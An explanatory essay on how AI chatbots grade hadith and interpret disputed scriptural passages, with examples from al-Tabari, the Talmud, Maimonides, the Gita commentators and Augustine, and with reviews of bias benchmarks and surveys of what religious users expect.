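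Older programs that classify hadith as authentic or fabricated have a similar weakness. *The Prophet said so!* (Fawzi, Magdy and Ross, 2024) examined a popular data set for this task, whose fabricated hadith come from websites where people ask scholars about doubtful sayings. The phrase "The messenger of God said" appeared in 16.3% of the authentic records and 2.6% of the fabricated ones. In a data set with equal numbers of each, 86% of the records containing the phrase would be authentic, so a program could classify those records with 86% accuracy from the phrase alone. *Fabricating Holiness* (Fawzi, Ross and Magdy, 2025) adds that researchers have mostly tested such programs on texts from hadith books, although people need help with sayings they come across in news articles and on social media.

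In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, Holm used the saying about China to test ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat and Usul.ai, which searches large libraries of Islamic texts before it answers. She asked each whether the saying was authentic and what its earliest source was. All four rejected it, which is unsurprising because the verdict is widely available online. Their sources varied more. Out of 3, Holm gave Usul.ai 3, DeepSeek 2, ChatGPT 1 and Le Chat, which cited Reddit, 0. Her grading of ChatGPT suggests that graders need to check sources carefully too. She marked it down for naming al-Khatib al-Baghdadi's *History of Baghdad*, which she considered the wrong book, but al-Albani lists that history among the works that contain the saying. It would be wrong as the earliest source, since al-Bazzar discussed the saying more than a century before al-Khatib wrote.

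Alit and Aris (2026), in *Analisis perbandingan respons ChatGPT dan Gemini dalam penyelidikan takhrīj al-ḥadīth*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini the chains for a hadith in Muslim's collection, "It is lie enough for a man to repeat everything he hears", and asked them to draw the tree and name the narrator in whom the chains meet. Both identified the main narrators correctly. Because the question contained all the names, this tested whether the models could read a chain, not whether they could judge it. The researchers gave no scores and didn't ask about the chain's best-known problem. Al-Daraqutni, a tenth-century critic, held that the correct version from Shu'ba, the narrator in whom the chains meet, omits the Companion Abu Hurayra, which leaves a gap before Muhammad.

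*The Usability of Artificial Intelligence in Isnad Criticism* (Kurt, 2025) compared how Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini judged the narrators in one chain with Kurt's own analysis, and found their opinions similar. A single chain is little evidence, and the models may have been repeating verdicts from the biographical dictionaries. Repeating those verdicts is useful if the models do it correctly, but *Analisis efektivitas dan akurasi ChatGPT-5.5 dalam proses takhrij hadis* (Aqilah, 2026) found that ChatGPT often didn't. Aqilah asked it to trace a hadith about what to say when someone sneezes, once from an account with a history of hadith questions and once from a new one, and checked the answers against the printed books.

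ChatGPT swapped two critics' verdicts on one narrator and invented comments by others. It claimed that al-Bukhari studied under Abd al-Aziz al-Majishun, who died about thirty years before al-Bukhari was born. It also gave the wrong hadith number for several collections, though the one for Ibn Majah's collection was off by only one and might fit another edition. One account correctly classed the report as *mashhur* but gave the wrong reason, citing the hadith's popularity instead of the number of narrators. The false claim about al-Bukhari's teacher is the most serious error for grading, because it makes a broken link between narrators look continuous.

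*Validitas data hadis dalam praktik takhrij hadis menggunakan ChatGPT* (Ghifari, 2025) concludes that ChatGPT does not trace all the chains of a report, evaluate its narrators or detect hidden defects. A program that did so would first have to work out which person each name refers to. Ya'la got this wrong when he confused the two men called Ibn Dinar. *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* (Haque and Islam, 2026) reports that one system for identifying narrators did well on artificial chains but worse on real ones. It also finds that most tests use the six main Sunni collections, whose texts are unusually tidy and whose grades are easy to find.

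A better test would use chains of narrators that a model can't have memorised. Researchers could take a sound hadith, replace one trustworthy narrator with a known liar, and see whether the model lowers the grade. They could also give it several versions of a little-known report and ask which narrator made a mistake. Until models pass tests like these, an AI should look up the grade and name the critic who gave it, or say that it couldn't find a grade.

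## What the classical commentators say

A classical commentator may write several pages about a single verse, and many of the opinions in them may be other people's. An AI can therefore quote a sentence accurately and still attribute to the commentator a view he rejected.

### How commentaries work

Al-Tabari's lists of earlier explanations are easy to misquote because his own choice comes near the end, after a phrase such as "the most correct of these opinions". He moves from one opinion to the next with "others said", so someone who searches for a word and copies the sentence around it will often quote a listed opinion instead of his conclusion.

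Some authors state an opponent's case before answering it. Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian, began his discussion of whether God exists in the *Summa Theologiae* with "It seems that God does not exist", then gave five arguments that God does. Sanskrit commentators call the opponent's case the *purvapaksha*, or prior view, and it can run for pages. The rabbis of the Talmud often put forward a proof, find a fault in it and move on to another.

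Printed editions add a further difficulty because they often put several authors on one page. A standard page of the Talmud has the Mishnah and the later discussion in the middle. Rashi's commentary runs down one side, and the *Tosafot*, notes by medieval scholars who frequently disagree with Rashi, run down the other. *Tafsir al-Jalalayn*, a short and very popular commentary on the Qur'an, has two authors, who both put their explanations between the words of the verses. Jalal al-Din al-Suyuti wrote the part on chapters 2 to 17, and his teacher Jalal al-Din al-Mahalli wrote nearly all the rest.

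Web pages can omit commentators' names. Sefaria's *Eye for an Eye*, a page of sources in an online library of Jewish texts, lists several unattributed comments on one verse. The first is by Sforno, a sixteenth-century Italian rabbi, and the third is by Nahmanides, who lived in Spain three centuries earlier and explained the verse differently.

An AI that retrieves al-Tabari's commentary can still attribute to him an opinion he rejected. If the developer's program cuts his comment on a verse into pieces, one piece may hold the rejected opinion and another his reasons for rejecting it. A search can then return only the first piece, labelled "al-Tabari". Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the whole comment on a verse together, or by labelling each piece with the person whose opinion it contains.

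### "An eye for an eye"

Exodus 21:24 reads "eye for eye, tooth for tooth, hand for hand, foot for foot". Leviticus 24 repeats the rule and adds that what a man has done to his neighbour shall be done to him. Other ancient laws from the region included both fines and physical retaliation. The laws of Ur-Nammu, a Sumerian king of about 2100 BC, set a fine of half a mina of silver for an eye. Under the laws of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon some 350 years later, a man who blinded an equal lost his own eye, but he could pay instead if the victim was of lower rank. *An Eye for an Eye*, a study by the Jewish commentary website AlHaTorah, prints both laws beside the biblical ones.

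The Mishnah assumes that a person who blinds another pays damages. The Babylonian Talmud (Bava Kamma 83b–84a) asks why, since God said "an eye for an eye", and offers ten proofs that the verse means monetary payment. Hadran's summary of the page, *Bava Kamma 84*, notes that the rabbis reject five of them.

The proofs for requiring payment that the Talmud rejects include some that modern readers find most persuasive. One rabbi argues that people's eyes differ in size, so no exchange could be equal. The Talmud replies that the law might mean sight for sight, whatever the size. Another rabbi asks what a court could do to a blind man who blinds someone. The Talmud replies that the court could punish offenders where possible and let the others go. The school of Hezekiah objects that the offender might die of the injury, losing both his eye and his life. The Talmud replies that the court could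 first judge whether he would survive. An AI that reports any of these as the Talmud's reason is quoting a real argument from the right page, but the Talmud does not rely on it.

One proof that stands comes from Rav Ashi, a Babylonian rabbi who died in about 427. He compares "eye for eye" with "ox for ox" in Exodus 21:36, where a man whose ox killed another man's ox plainly has to pay. Both phrases use the Hebrew word *tachat* ("for" or "in place of"), so he concludes that both require payment.

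Jewish commentators distinguish the plain sense of a text, or *peshat*, from a homiletic reading, or *derash*. Peshat is what the words mean in context according to ordinary grammar and usage. Derash draws a further teaching from details such as a repeated phrase or a word that two passages share. Rav Ashi's comparison is derash, and so is the explanation of why the Torah mentions the kid in its mother's milk three times. Derash often supports a binding rule in Jewish law, so the word "homiletic" can mislead English readers, who may think of a sermon that nobody has to follow.

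For "an eye for an eye", the plain sense and the law seem to differ. Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals' *Paired Perspectives on the Parashah* explains that medieval commentators wanted to show that the rabbis' ruling was convincing as a reading of the text, as well as binding. They went about it in several ways, and earlier Jewish writers had not all accepted the ruling to begin with:

| Writer | What the verse means |
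| --- | --- |
| Philo (first century) | The offender loses an eye, if the victim was free. |
| Josephus (first century) | The offender loses an eye, unless the victim chooses to accept money. |
| Saadia Gaon (tenth century) | The offender pays, because nobody could carry out the literal penalty fairly. |
| Abraham ibn Ezra (twelfth century) | The offender deserves to lose an eye if he does not pay. |
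| Nahmanides (thirteenth century) | The offender pays. If he can't, he owes a debt, and the court never maims him. |
| Sforno (sixteenth century) | Strict justice would take an eye, but tradition requires money, because people cannot measure an injury exactly. |

Nahmanides also considers whether the verse, in its plain sense, might mean that an offender suffers any permanent injury he caused but pays for one that will heal. He then objects that the verse includes wounds and bruises, which do heal, and he ends by affirming that the tradition is true. Quoting only the middle of his comment would make him appear to support maiming.

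Saadia's view is known here through Ibn Ezra, who recounts an argument between Saadia and Ben Zuta, a Karaite (a Jew who rejects the rabbis' oral law). In the English translation on Sefaria, Saadia asks how a court could punish a man whose blow took away a third of someone's sight, since no one could inflict exactly the same damage. Ben Zuta quotes Leviticus against him. Saadia answers with Samson, who said he had done to the Philistines as they did to him, although they had taken his wife and he had burned their crops in response. When Ben Zuta asks what happens if the offender is too poor to pay, Saadia replies that a poor man may become rich, but a blind offender could never pay with his eye.

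A commentary from JTS (2024), the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, credits Saadia with the sentence after the debate, which says that the offender deserves to lose his eye if he does not pay his ransom. Nahmanides, whose comment is available in English on hebrewbible.app, credits it to Ibn Ezra. Nahmanides is almost certainly right, since Saadia argues throughout the debate that the verse cannot mean an actual eye. Medieval Hebrew has no quotation marks, so the text doesn't mark where Saadia stops speaking and Ibn Ezra resumes, and a language model can confuse the two just as trained readers can.

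### Maimonides in two books

Maimonides, a twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, wrote two things about the verse that are hard to reconcile. In the *Guide of the Perplexed*, his main philosophical work, he gives reasons for the commandments and says that a man who mutilates his neighbour's limb "must himself lose a limb" (part 3, chapter 41, in the translation on the online library CCEL). In his law code, the *Mishneh Torah*, he says that the penalty is money, that this interpretation came down from Moses, and that every Jewish court since then has followed it.

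A short quotation of the passage in the *Guide* would leave out the warning that follows. In the version Bazak translates in *Peshat and Midrash Halakha*, Maimonides tells readers not to worry for now that courts actually impose a payment, because he is explaining the reason for the verse and not the reason for the law. An AI that quoted only the words about losing a limb would make Maimonides, who wrote one of the most influential Jewish law codes, appear to advocate putting out eyes.

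Bazak does not think the warning removes the difficulty. In the *Guide*, Maimonides takes the plain meaning to be physical punishment, but in the *Mishneh Torah* he argues from the wording of Exodus that the Torah itself means payment. AlHaTorah groups him with Sforno, reading both as holding that the verse states what the offender deserves, not what a court should do. There is some support for this in the *Mishneh Torah*, where Maimonides writes at one point that the offender deserves to lose a limb and therefore has to pay. An essay from Yeshivat Har Etzion, a religious college in Israel, reads the *Guide* as teaching a lesson about interpretation, while the oral law decides what people do. Maimonides wrote that he had an explanation of the law but would give it only in person. His son Abraham confirmed that he had kept it secret, so nobody can now be sure what it was.

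"What does the Torah say about injuring someone?" and "What does Judaism teach about it?" therefore need different answers. To the first, an AI could reply:

Exodus 21:24 says "eye for eye, tooth for tooth". On its own, the verse appears to mean that the offender should suffer the same injury, and some ancient Jewish writers read it that way. The rabbis of the Talmud interpreted it as requiring the offender to pay compensation, and Jewish law follows them.

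The answer to the second question should begin by saying that Jewish law requires an offender to compensate the victim and does not permit a court to injure the offender in return. The Mishnah lists five kinds of compensation, for permanent damage, pain, medical costs, lost time and humiliation. A person who asks only what Judaism teaches may not need to hear about Philo or Ibn Ezra.

### "No compulsion in religion"

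Qur'an 2:256 begins "There is no compulsion in religion" and adds that right guidance has become distinct from error. People often quote it to show that Islam forbids forced conversion. Others reply that a later command to fight unbelievers cancelled it. Each side can quote a paragraph from al-Tabari's comment on the verse in its support, although he agreed with neither.

Al-Tabari reports three main opinions. The first connects the verse with families in Medina. Before Islam, a woman whose babies kept dying might vow to raise a surviving child as a Jew. When Muhammad expelled the Jewish tribe of Banu al-Nadir from the town, some of these children were living among them, and their relatives, now Muslims, wanted to keep them and make them convert. On this account, God sent the verse to forbid that. Another version of the story concerns a Muslim father with two Christian sons.

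The second opinion is that the verse protects only certain groups. Qatada, an authority from Basra who died in about 735, held that Muslims forced the idolaters of Arabia to accept Islam, but left Jews, Christians and Zoroastrians alone if they paid the *jizya*, a tax on non-Muslims.

The third opinion is that God abrogated the verse. Abrogation (*naskh*) means that a later revelation replaces the ruling of an earlier one, although the earlier words may remain in the Qur'an. Ibn Zayd, another early commentator, said the verse belonged to a time before God commanded Muslims to fight.

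Al-Tabari prefers the second opinion. His argument against abrogation runs like this:

1. A later ruling abrogates an earlier one only if the two cannot both be in force.
2. The words "no compulsion" can apply to a limited group, namely people from whom Muslims may accept the jizya.
3. Muslims agree that Muhammad did compel some people, such as Arab idolaters and those who left Islam, and accepted the tax from others.
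4. If the verse covers only the second group, it does not conflict with the commands to fight, so there is no reason to call it abrogated.

He then turns to the story of the Medinan children, which he doesn't reject. He says a verse can come down because of one family and still apply to everyone in the same position.

Al-Tabari's conclusion depends mostly on the second step, because the Arabic of the verse mentions no limit and no tax. He takes the limit from Muslim reports of Muhammad's conduct, so a reader who weighs those reports differently could accept his rule about abrogation and still reach another conclusion. Muhammad al-Tahir ibn Ashur, a Tunisian commentator who died in 1973, thought the verse came late in Muhammad's life and itself replaced the command to fight people until they became Muslims. Many Muslims today read the verse as a general ban on forced conversion.

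If someone asks what al-Tabari thought of this verse, an AI could answer:

Al-Tabari reports that some early authorities considered the verse abrogated, but he disagrees. He thinks it still applies and forbids Muslims to force conversion on Jews, Christians, Zoroastrians and others who are allowed to pay the tax on non-Muslims. He does not extend it to Arab idolaters or to people who leave Islam. Many modern Muslim scholars read the verse more broadly.

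The user didn't ask for the last sentence, which is about other people's views, but it is worth adding here because someone who hears only al-Tabari's opinion may take it for the view of all Muslims.

### Shankara and Ramanuja on one verse of the *Gita*

Near the end of the *Bhagavad Gita*, Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna, "Abandon all dharmas and take refuge in me alone" (18:66), and promises to free him from all sins. *Dharma* can mean duty, law or religious practice. Krishna has spent much of the poem urging Arjuna to do his duty and fight, so any commentator has to explain what Krishna is now telling him to give up.

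Shankara, who lived in about the eighth century, held that each person's true self is identical with Brahman, the one ultimate reality. He takes "all dharmas" to mean all works, good and bad. For him, taking refuge in Krishna means knowing that nothing exists apart from Krishna, and this knowledge frees a person. After explaining the words, Shankara begins a long discussion of whether liberation comes from knowledge, works or both. He presents the case for combining them before arguing that knowledge alone is enough, so a passage from the first part of the discussion may state the view he rejects.

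Ramanuja, a theologian of the eleventh and twelfth centuries, held that souls are real and distinct and depend on a personal God. He gives two explanations of the same line. In the first, Arjuna should keep performing his duties as worship but give up any claim to their results and any belief that he brings them about. In the second, Arjuna fears that he cannot begin the path of devotion because the rites to atone for his many past sins would take more than a lifetime. Krishna tells Arjuna to give up those rites and rely on him instead.

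An AI would be wrong, on either explanation, to say that Ramanuja allows people to abandon their duties. Later teachers in his tradition read this verse as teaching a separate path of complete surrender to God, open to people who cannot practise sustained devotion. Scholars disagree about whether Ramanuja himself taught that path. An AI that finds this reading in a modern handbook should attribute it to the later teachers.

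Both men are commenting on the same Sanskrit words, and their disagreement comes mostly from what each already believed about God and the self. Their followers would not agree on a single answer to "What does *Gita* 18:66 mean?", but it is fairly clear what Shankara took it to mean.

### Augustine on the rock

A commentator can also disagree with himself. In Matthew 16:18, Jesus tells Peter, whose name means "rock", that he will build his church "on this rock". Catholics cite the verse to support the authority of the popes, whom they regard as Peter's successors. Many Protestants reply that the rock is Christ or Peter's faith in him.

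Both sides can cite Augustine, the North African bishop who became the most influential of the Latin Church Fathers. The Church Fathers are the Christian writers of roughly the first seven or eight centuries whom later churches treat as authorities. In an early work that is now lost, Augustine said that Peter was the rock on which the church was built. Later he often explained that the rock was Christ, whom Peter had just called the Son of God. In the *Retractations*, a review of his own writings from near the end of his life, he recorded both interpretations and left the reader to choose the more probable one.

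Augustine first took the rock in Matthew 16:18 to be Peter, later preferred to take it to be Christ, and never ruled out the first reading. An AI should say all of this, because a single accurate quotation from him can show very little about his settled view. His later preference doesn't show that he rejected Rome's authority, because he could respect the bishop of Rome for reasons unrelated to this verse.

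### How to test a claim of consensus

Commentators and their modern readers often claim that everybody agreed. *Eye for an Eye*, from the Jewish educational organisation Aish, says there is no evidence that Jews ever practised the literal penalty, and that the Talmud does not contain "the slightest hint" that anyone took the verse literally. The first claim is about what courts did and the second is about how people read the text, so each needs its own evidence.

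No known record describes a rabbinic court putting out an eye, but Moshe Shmuel Glasner, a Hungarian rabbi who died in 1924, thought an early court might have done so. Maimonides had ruled that a later high court may overturn a law that earlier rabbis derived by reasoning from verses, and the Talmud derives the rule that "an eye for an eye" means payment in this way. Glasner's argument shows that a court could legally have imposed the literal penalty at some stage, but it isn't evidence that any court did.

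The page of the Talmud that Aish cites contradicts the claim about how people read the verse. Following the ten proofs, it quotes Rabbi Eliezer, who taught in the late first and early second centuries, as saying that "an eye for an eye" means an actual eye. After a doubt is raised about whether he could have meant this, Rav Ashi explains that he was talking about a payment of money based on the value of the offender's eye instead of the victim's. Rav Ashi may be right, but AlHaTorah points out that in three manuscripts of the *Mekhilta*, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, Rabbi Eliezer appears to require an actual eye when the injury was deliberate. Early printed editions have "money" instead, perhaps because someone adjusted the text to fit the Talmud.

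Bazak uses the same evidence against Maimonides, who wrote that no sage from Moses to Rav Ashi had ever disputed the point. He cites a medieval collection in which Rabbi Eliezer says that the offender does not pay but suffers the injury himself. Outside the rabbinic movement, Philo, Josephus and many Karaites read the verse literally. One manuscript of a rabbinic commentary on an old list of festivals attributes the literal reading to the Boethusians, a Jewish group that opposed the rabbis' predecessors.

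"Jews never took the verse literally" is false, but "Rabbinic law since the Talmud has required payment" is true. "All the rabbis of the Talmud required payment" is probably true if Rav Ashi understood Rabbi Eliezer correctly, and otherwise false. To judge such claims, an AI has to know which people and period each one covers, and what exactly those people are supposed to have agreed on. Then it should look for someone who disagreed, since one clear dissenter is enough to refute a claim of unanimity. Even a hundred supporting quotations cannot prove unanimity, because many works are lost.

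Counting the commentators who agree can also mislead, because later authors often copied earlier ones. Ten who agree may add little evidence beyond the first, as with manuscripts that descend from one copy.

Counting commentators can still help to test a strong claim, such as the claim that they all agreed. In 1546 the Catholic Council of Trent forbade anyone to interpret scripture against "the unanimous consent of the Fathers". Peter Kenrick, the archbishop of St Louis, opposed a formal declaration that the pope is infallible, and in 1870 he prepared a speech for the First Vatican Council in which he counted the Fathers' interpretations of the rock in Matthew 16. Of the 85 he counted, 44 took the rock to be the faith that Peter had confessed, 17 Peter himself, 16 Christ, and 8 all the apostles.

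Kenrick had a reason to want that result, and his categories overlap, since Augustine belongs in two of them. Catholic writers reply that the rock can be both Peter and the faith he confessed, and the modern catechism describes it both ways. Even so, the Fathers did not unanimously identify the rock as Peter alone.

"Consensus" doesn't always mean unanimity. In Islamic legal theory, consensus (*ijma*) is the agreement of qualified scholars. Most theorists held that one dissenter prevents it, but later jurists report that al-Tabari thought one or two dissenters did not. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the ninth-century founder of one of the four Sunni schools, reportedly called anyone who claimed a consensus a liar. He said people might have disagreed without the speaker knowing it, so a scholar should say "I know of no disagreement". An AI can follow the same advice. If it has found four classical commentators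 who agree, it can name them, and if a particular scholar declared a consensus, it can say who and when.

### Which interpreters chatbots favour

A chatbot can also present only one tradition's interpretation, without claiming a consensus. Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues examined this in *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (2026), a pilot study for the Bible Society, a British charity. They chose questions on which Christians disagree and looked at which traditions the answers favoured. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* lists the systems as ChatGPT and four specialised products: Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat and Bible Chat. Bible Chat has 25 million users, according to the Bible Society's Toby Beresford.

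Creighton (2026) reports in *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* that the researchers asked six questions, three about biblical theology and three asking for an explanation of particular verses. They disguised their location so that the chatbots would treat them as users in different countries, and graded the answers partly on whether these took into account the author's intention, the literary form and other passages of scripture. Rees Green, in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society*, quotes some of the questions, including "What does Exodus 3-4 mean in my context?" and "What does the Bible say about equality between men and women?"

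The answers favoured the interpretive approaches of evangelicals, Protestants who emphasise personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. They gave little attention to symbolic or sacramental readings, or to readings based on church tradition, and tended to be conservative about sexuality. The chatbots also used their methods inconsistently and sometimes ignored other approaches without explaining why. The researchers were struck by how pious ChatGPT sounded. It began some answers with "Ah, the Bible!" and offered to accompany users who were struggling with their faith.

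Six questions are too few to show how often a typical user would meet this bias, and graders from another tradition might have scored the answers differently. The Bible Society is also developing its own AI tool, so it stands to benefit from the shortcomings of existing ones. Still, the omissions matter most when a question looks purely descriptive. On equality between the sexes, Galatians 3:28 says that there is neither "male nor female" in Christ, and 1 Timothy 2:12 does not permit a woman to teach or have authority over a man. Evangelicals themselves disagree about how to read the two together. An answer that presents one reading as what the Bible says relies on a particular interpreter without naming one.

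Training material could explain part of the result for the specialised apps, since Rees Green reports that the developers of Bible GPT trained it on evangelical Bible studies. But general-purpose models seem to lean the same way. *THE FELLOWSHIP OF THY LLMs* (2026) gave identical prompts about 1 Corinthians 6–7 to six AI systems, including Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. These chapters contain words whose meaning scholars dispute, such as *arsenokoitai* in 6:9, which many modern translations connect with homosexuality. By default, every system settled every ambiguous term in favour of one interpretive tradition. Of the commentaries the systems recommended, 63% were conservative evangelical works, and none were by scholars who study the social history of the period.

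The same study then asked each system for the strongest case for another reading, and judged those answers more rigorous. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a model asked to argue for a position will usually argue for it well, whether or not the position is right. The figure for commentaries doesn't depend on a judgment of rigor. It suggests that a user who asks a chatbot what to read may get a list from one part of Protestantism, and may not notice if the chatbot calls it "the best commentaries on 1 Corinthians".

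Models' answers can also favour one school of Islamic law. Besides its questions on hadith, the benchmark by Abdelaal and colleagues includes 4,000 on Islamic law, with a task designed to detect this preference. The preferences varied between models, so two chatbots might answer the same question about eating crab differently.

*IslamicTurathBench* (2026) comes closer to testing knowledge of the commentators themselves. Between December 2025 and March 2026, it tested ten systems, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and the Arabic model ALLaM, on the classical Islamic scholarly tradition. It reports results by discipline and by how much scholarship a question requires. Two of the ten, Fanar-Sadiq and Islamic-RAG, are complete products, so their scores reflect the whole system and not only the model's recall. Researchers have done much less testing of this kind on the Talmud, the Church Fathers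 and Sanskrit commentary.

Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model confuses an author's own view with one he reports, because the model may recognise the right option without being able to understand the commentary. Researchers could instead give the model all of al-Tabari's comment on Qur'an 2:256 and ask which opinion he prefers, then remove his conclusion and ask again. The correct answer would then be that the passage does not show which opinion he chose.

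## What religious communities expect of an answer

A chatbot that settles a disputed passage in favour of one church will annoy members of the others, and one that lists every church's reading will annoy people who wanted an answer. Barna, an American firm that polls Christians, asked people which they would prefer. Its report *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* covers two online surveys, of 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. Barna did the research with Gloo, which sells technology to churches, including AI tools.

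Large majorities said they were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture: 74% of all the adults, 83% of practising Christians and 94% of the pastors. Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology* adds a figure of 77% for Christians who don't practise. The groups differed much more over what AI should do where interpretations conflict:

| What AI should do | Pastors | Practising Christians |
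| --- | --- | --- |
| Present all the major interpretations without saying which is correct | 60% | 26% |
| Name the best interpretation | 10% | 26% |
| Not interpret such passages at all | 9% | about 20% |

Practising Christians were also about four times as likely as pastors to want only the most widely accepted interpretation. Only the pastors had a clear favourite among these options.

Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, attributes the pastors' preference to their work, since they write dozens of sermons a year and compare several commentaries before deciding what to teach. A less flattering explanation is that giving the verdict is part of a pastor's job.

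A second question was about how AI should handle its own uncertainty about a contested passage. The most popular choice in every group was to show several interpretations side by side. Pastors' second choice, at 32%, was for AI to cite the scholarly disagreement and name the sources behind it. Practising Christians' second choice was a caveat or disclaimer, from which people can learn that a dispute exists but not where to read about it.

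Religion Unplugged notes that the survey questions named no particular passages, so one person may have been thinking of the end of the world and another of women preachers. Barna gives the pastors' margin of error as 2.8 points, although the usual figure for a random sample of 442 is nearly 5. The gap of 34 points on the first option is far larger than either. More seriously, Barna surveyed no Catholic priests, Orthodox clergy, rabbis or imams as groups, and nobody outside the United States. A representative sample of 1,514 American adults contains perhaps thirty Jews and fewer than twenty Muslims. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these figures about what Muslims want, although Islam accounts for the largest share of ChatGPT's religious requests.

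### Listing every major reading

The survey's options correspond to three policies a developer could adopt, and one disputed sentence is enough to compare them. In Matthew 26:26 Jesus hands his disciples bread and says "this is my body". Catholics hold that the bread at Mass becomes Christ's body, though it still looks and tastes like bread. Lutherans hold that his body is truly present with the bread. Many Reformed Christians believe they receive Christ spiritually, and most Baptists treat the bread as a memorial. Martin Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli met at Marburg in 1529 and could not agree on what "is" means in this verse, though they agreed on its wording.

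A chatbot that follows the pastors' favourite policy would describe all four positions and stop. The best argument for this is that the disagreement is a fact about Christianity, so an answer that omits it is incomplete. The policy also works when the chatbot knows nothing about the person asking, and it leaves the decision to that person, who has to live with it.

The main weakness of listing the major readings is that somebody has to decide which ones are major, and the list makes them look equally well supported. That does little harm with "this is my body", but it would mislead readers about the three heavenly witnesses in 1 John, because almost all the manuscript evidence is on one side. A list can also be unhelpful to someone with a narrower question. A Lutheran preparing a confirmation class wants to know what Lutherans teach, and may not need the Baptist view.

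### Answering from the consensus of a tradition

The second policy is to answer from within the tradition the question is about. *AI Christian Benchmark*, published by The Gospel Coalition, an American network of evangelical Protestants, makes the fullest case for it. The Coalition recommends that, for every religion, AI answer from "the consensus of its adherents", then name the tradition it has followed and offer other perspectives.

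It makes sense to answer "What is the gospel?" from within Christianity, because the word comes from Christianity and the person asking probably wants its Christian meaning. Some chatbots answered questions like this by surveying the world's religions. Google's Gemini, for example, set Muslim, Jewish, atheist, Baha'i and Druze views beside the Christian ones. The Gospel Coalition objects that such answers hedge Christian teaching and present it as one option among many.

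The Gospel Coalition asked the free versions of seven AI platforms seven of the questions about Christianity that people had most often typed into Google, including "Who is Jesus?", "Is the Bible reliable?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" It gave the platforms no added context. Seven scholars edited the marking guides and graded the answers by hand. A score of at least 65 out of 100 means that an answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A score of at least 80 means that it also reflects The Gospel Coalition's own doctrinal statements and other historic Protestant creeds.

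The executive summary of Graham (2025) gives the highest overall score, 64, to DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 61, GPT-4o at 59, Grok 4 at 52, Claude 4 Sonnet at 50, and a Meta model listed as Llama 3.7 at 40. Developers have since replaced most of these models. The question "What is the gospel?" averaged 66, and no other question averaged above 57.

Llama's answer on the resurrection was that there is limited empirical evidence either way and that belief depends largely on faith. DeepSeek's answer, which scored far better, was that believers consider the resurrection a fact and that many scholars think it highly probable, "regardless of their personal interpretation". That last phrase suggests that scholars reach this conclusion whatever their own beliefs, but most who defend it are Christians. A high score therefore shows agreement with a creed, and an answer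 that misrepresents the scholarship can still get one.

The marking scheme also illustrates the main objection to the policy, that somebody has to decide whose consensus counts. All seven graders come from evangelical Protestant circles. A Catholic account of the gospel could reach the Nicene mark and still miss the Protestant one. Jehovah's Witnesses and Latter-day Saints consider themselves Christians but do not accept the creed's doctrine of God, so an accurate statement of their beliefs would presumably score below 65. Christians have no consensus on what "this is my body" means, so the policy works well there only if the user names a church.

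The Gospel Coalition acknowledges that it published early and tested few enough questions for people to grade the answers by hand. It is less cautious in blaming the low scores on alignment, the training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. It argues that models could hardly have kept producing the same opening sentences without human intervention. But a language model given the same question will often begin the same way, because it tends to produce the most probable words. The models also differ in size and training text, which could account for some of the gap. Sorting the results also takes judgment, as the original publication lists three platforms as leading readers away from Christianity and two as taking an "all sides" approach, while slides on the benchmark from the G20 Interfaith Forum list two as leading away and three as giving pluralist answers.

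The benchmark's scores matter less than its remark that every platform could earn full marks if the user asked for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. The models could already state the doctrine, so the dispute is about how they should answer when a user doesn't specify a tradition.

Another test found a similar pattern in newer models. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) scored 36 of them on how well their answers support a good life, first by general criteria and then by Christian ones. On questions of faith, the average score was 80 by the general criteria and 50 by the Christian ones. In December 2025, Gloo had complained that models often collapse Christianity into "generic spirituality". A chatbot that replaces "grace" with "inner peace" is discussing a different idea, and any Christian could object to that without wanting special treatment.

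The exact numbers are less reliable, because two OpenAI models did the grading. GPT OSS 120B, a model anyone can download, scored zero on several faith questions in December and in the 70s and 80s on the same questions in June. The published model had not changed, so the difference, which Gloo treats as improvement, must come from chance, the settings used to run the model, or the graders.

### Naming the best-supported reading

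A quarter of practising Christians want AI to say which interpretation is best. They have a strong case where the evidence strongly favours one reading, as it does for the three heavenly witnesses. An AI that withheld the scholars' verdict to stay neutral would leave the user knowing less than they could learn from the sources.

Judging which reading is "best supported" requires a standard of evidence. People with very different beliefs accept much the same evidence about manuscripts. But on the meaning of "this is my body", a Catholic counts church teaching as evidence and a Baptist doesn't, so an AI that calls one reading best supported takes a side on church authority. It would also be taking that side in millions of conversations at once. Copeland worries that if thousands of pastors rely on the same tools, they will converge on the same quick answers.

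The three policies therefore suit different questions. An AI can name the best-supported answer when the parties share the standards that decide it. When the user names a tradition, or is clearly speaking from within one, the AI should give that tradition's teaching and label it as such. In other cases, the pastors' policy is the safest default, provided the AI also states how common each reading is.

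### Who has the authority to interpret

Many religious authorities are more concerned with whether people treat an AI as entitled to choose an interpretation than with which one it chooses. Muslim institutions have gone furthest in setting out what an AI may do.

A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a question about Islamic law. Dar Al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas in Egypt, holds in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* that Muslims may use AI in principle but may not rely on it for a fatwa. Its first set of reasons is about the quality of the answers, which may be wrong or contradict established rulings, and which come from applications that cannot weigh changing customs and circumstances. The second is about the mufti, the scholar who gives fatwas, who must be a legally accountable Muslim, trustworthy and of upright character. Better models could weaken the first set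 of reasons but could not meet the requirements in the second, because those concern who answers for the ruling.

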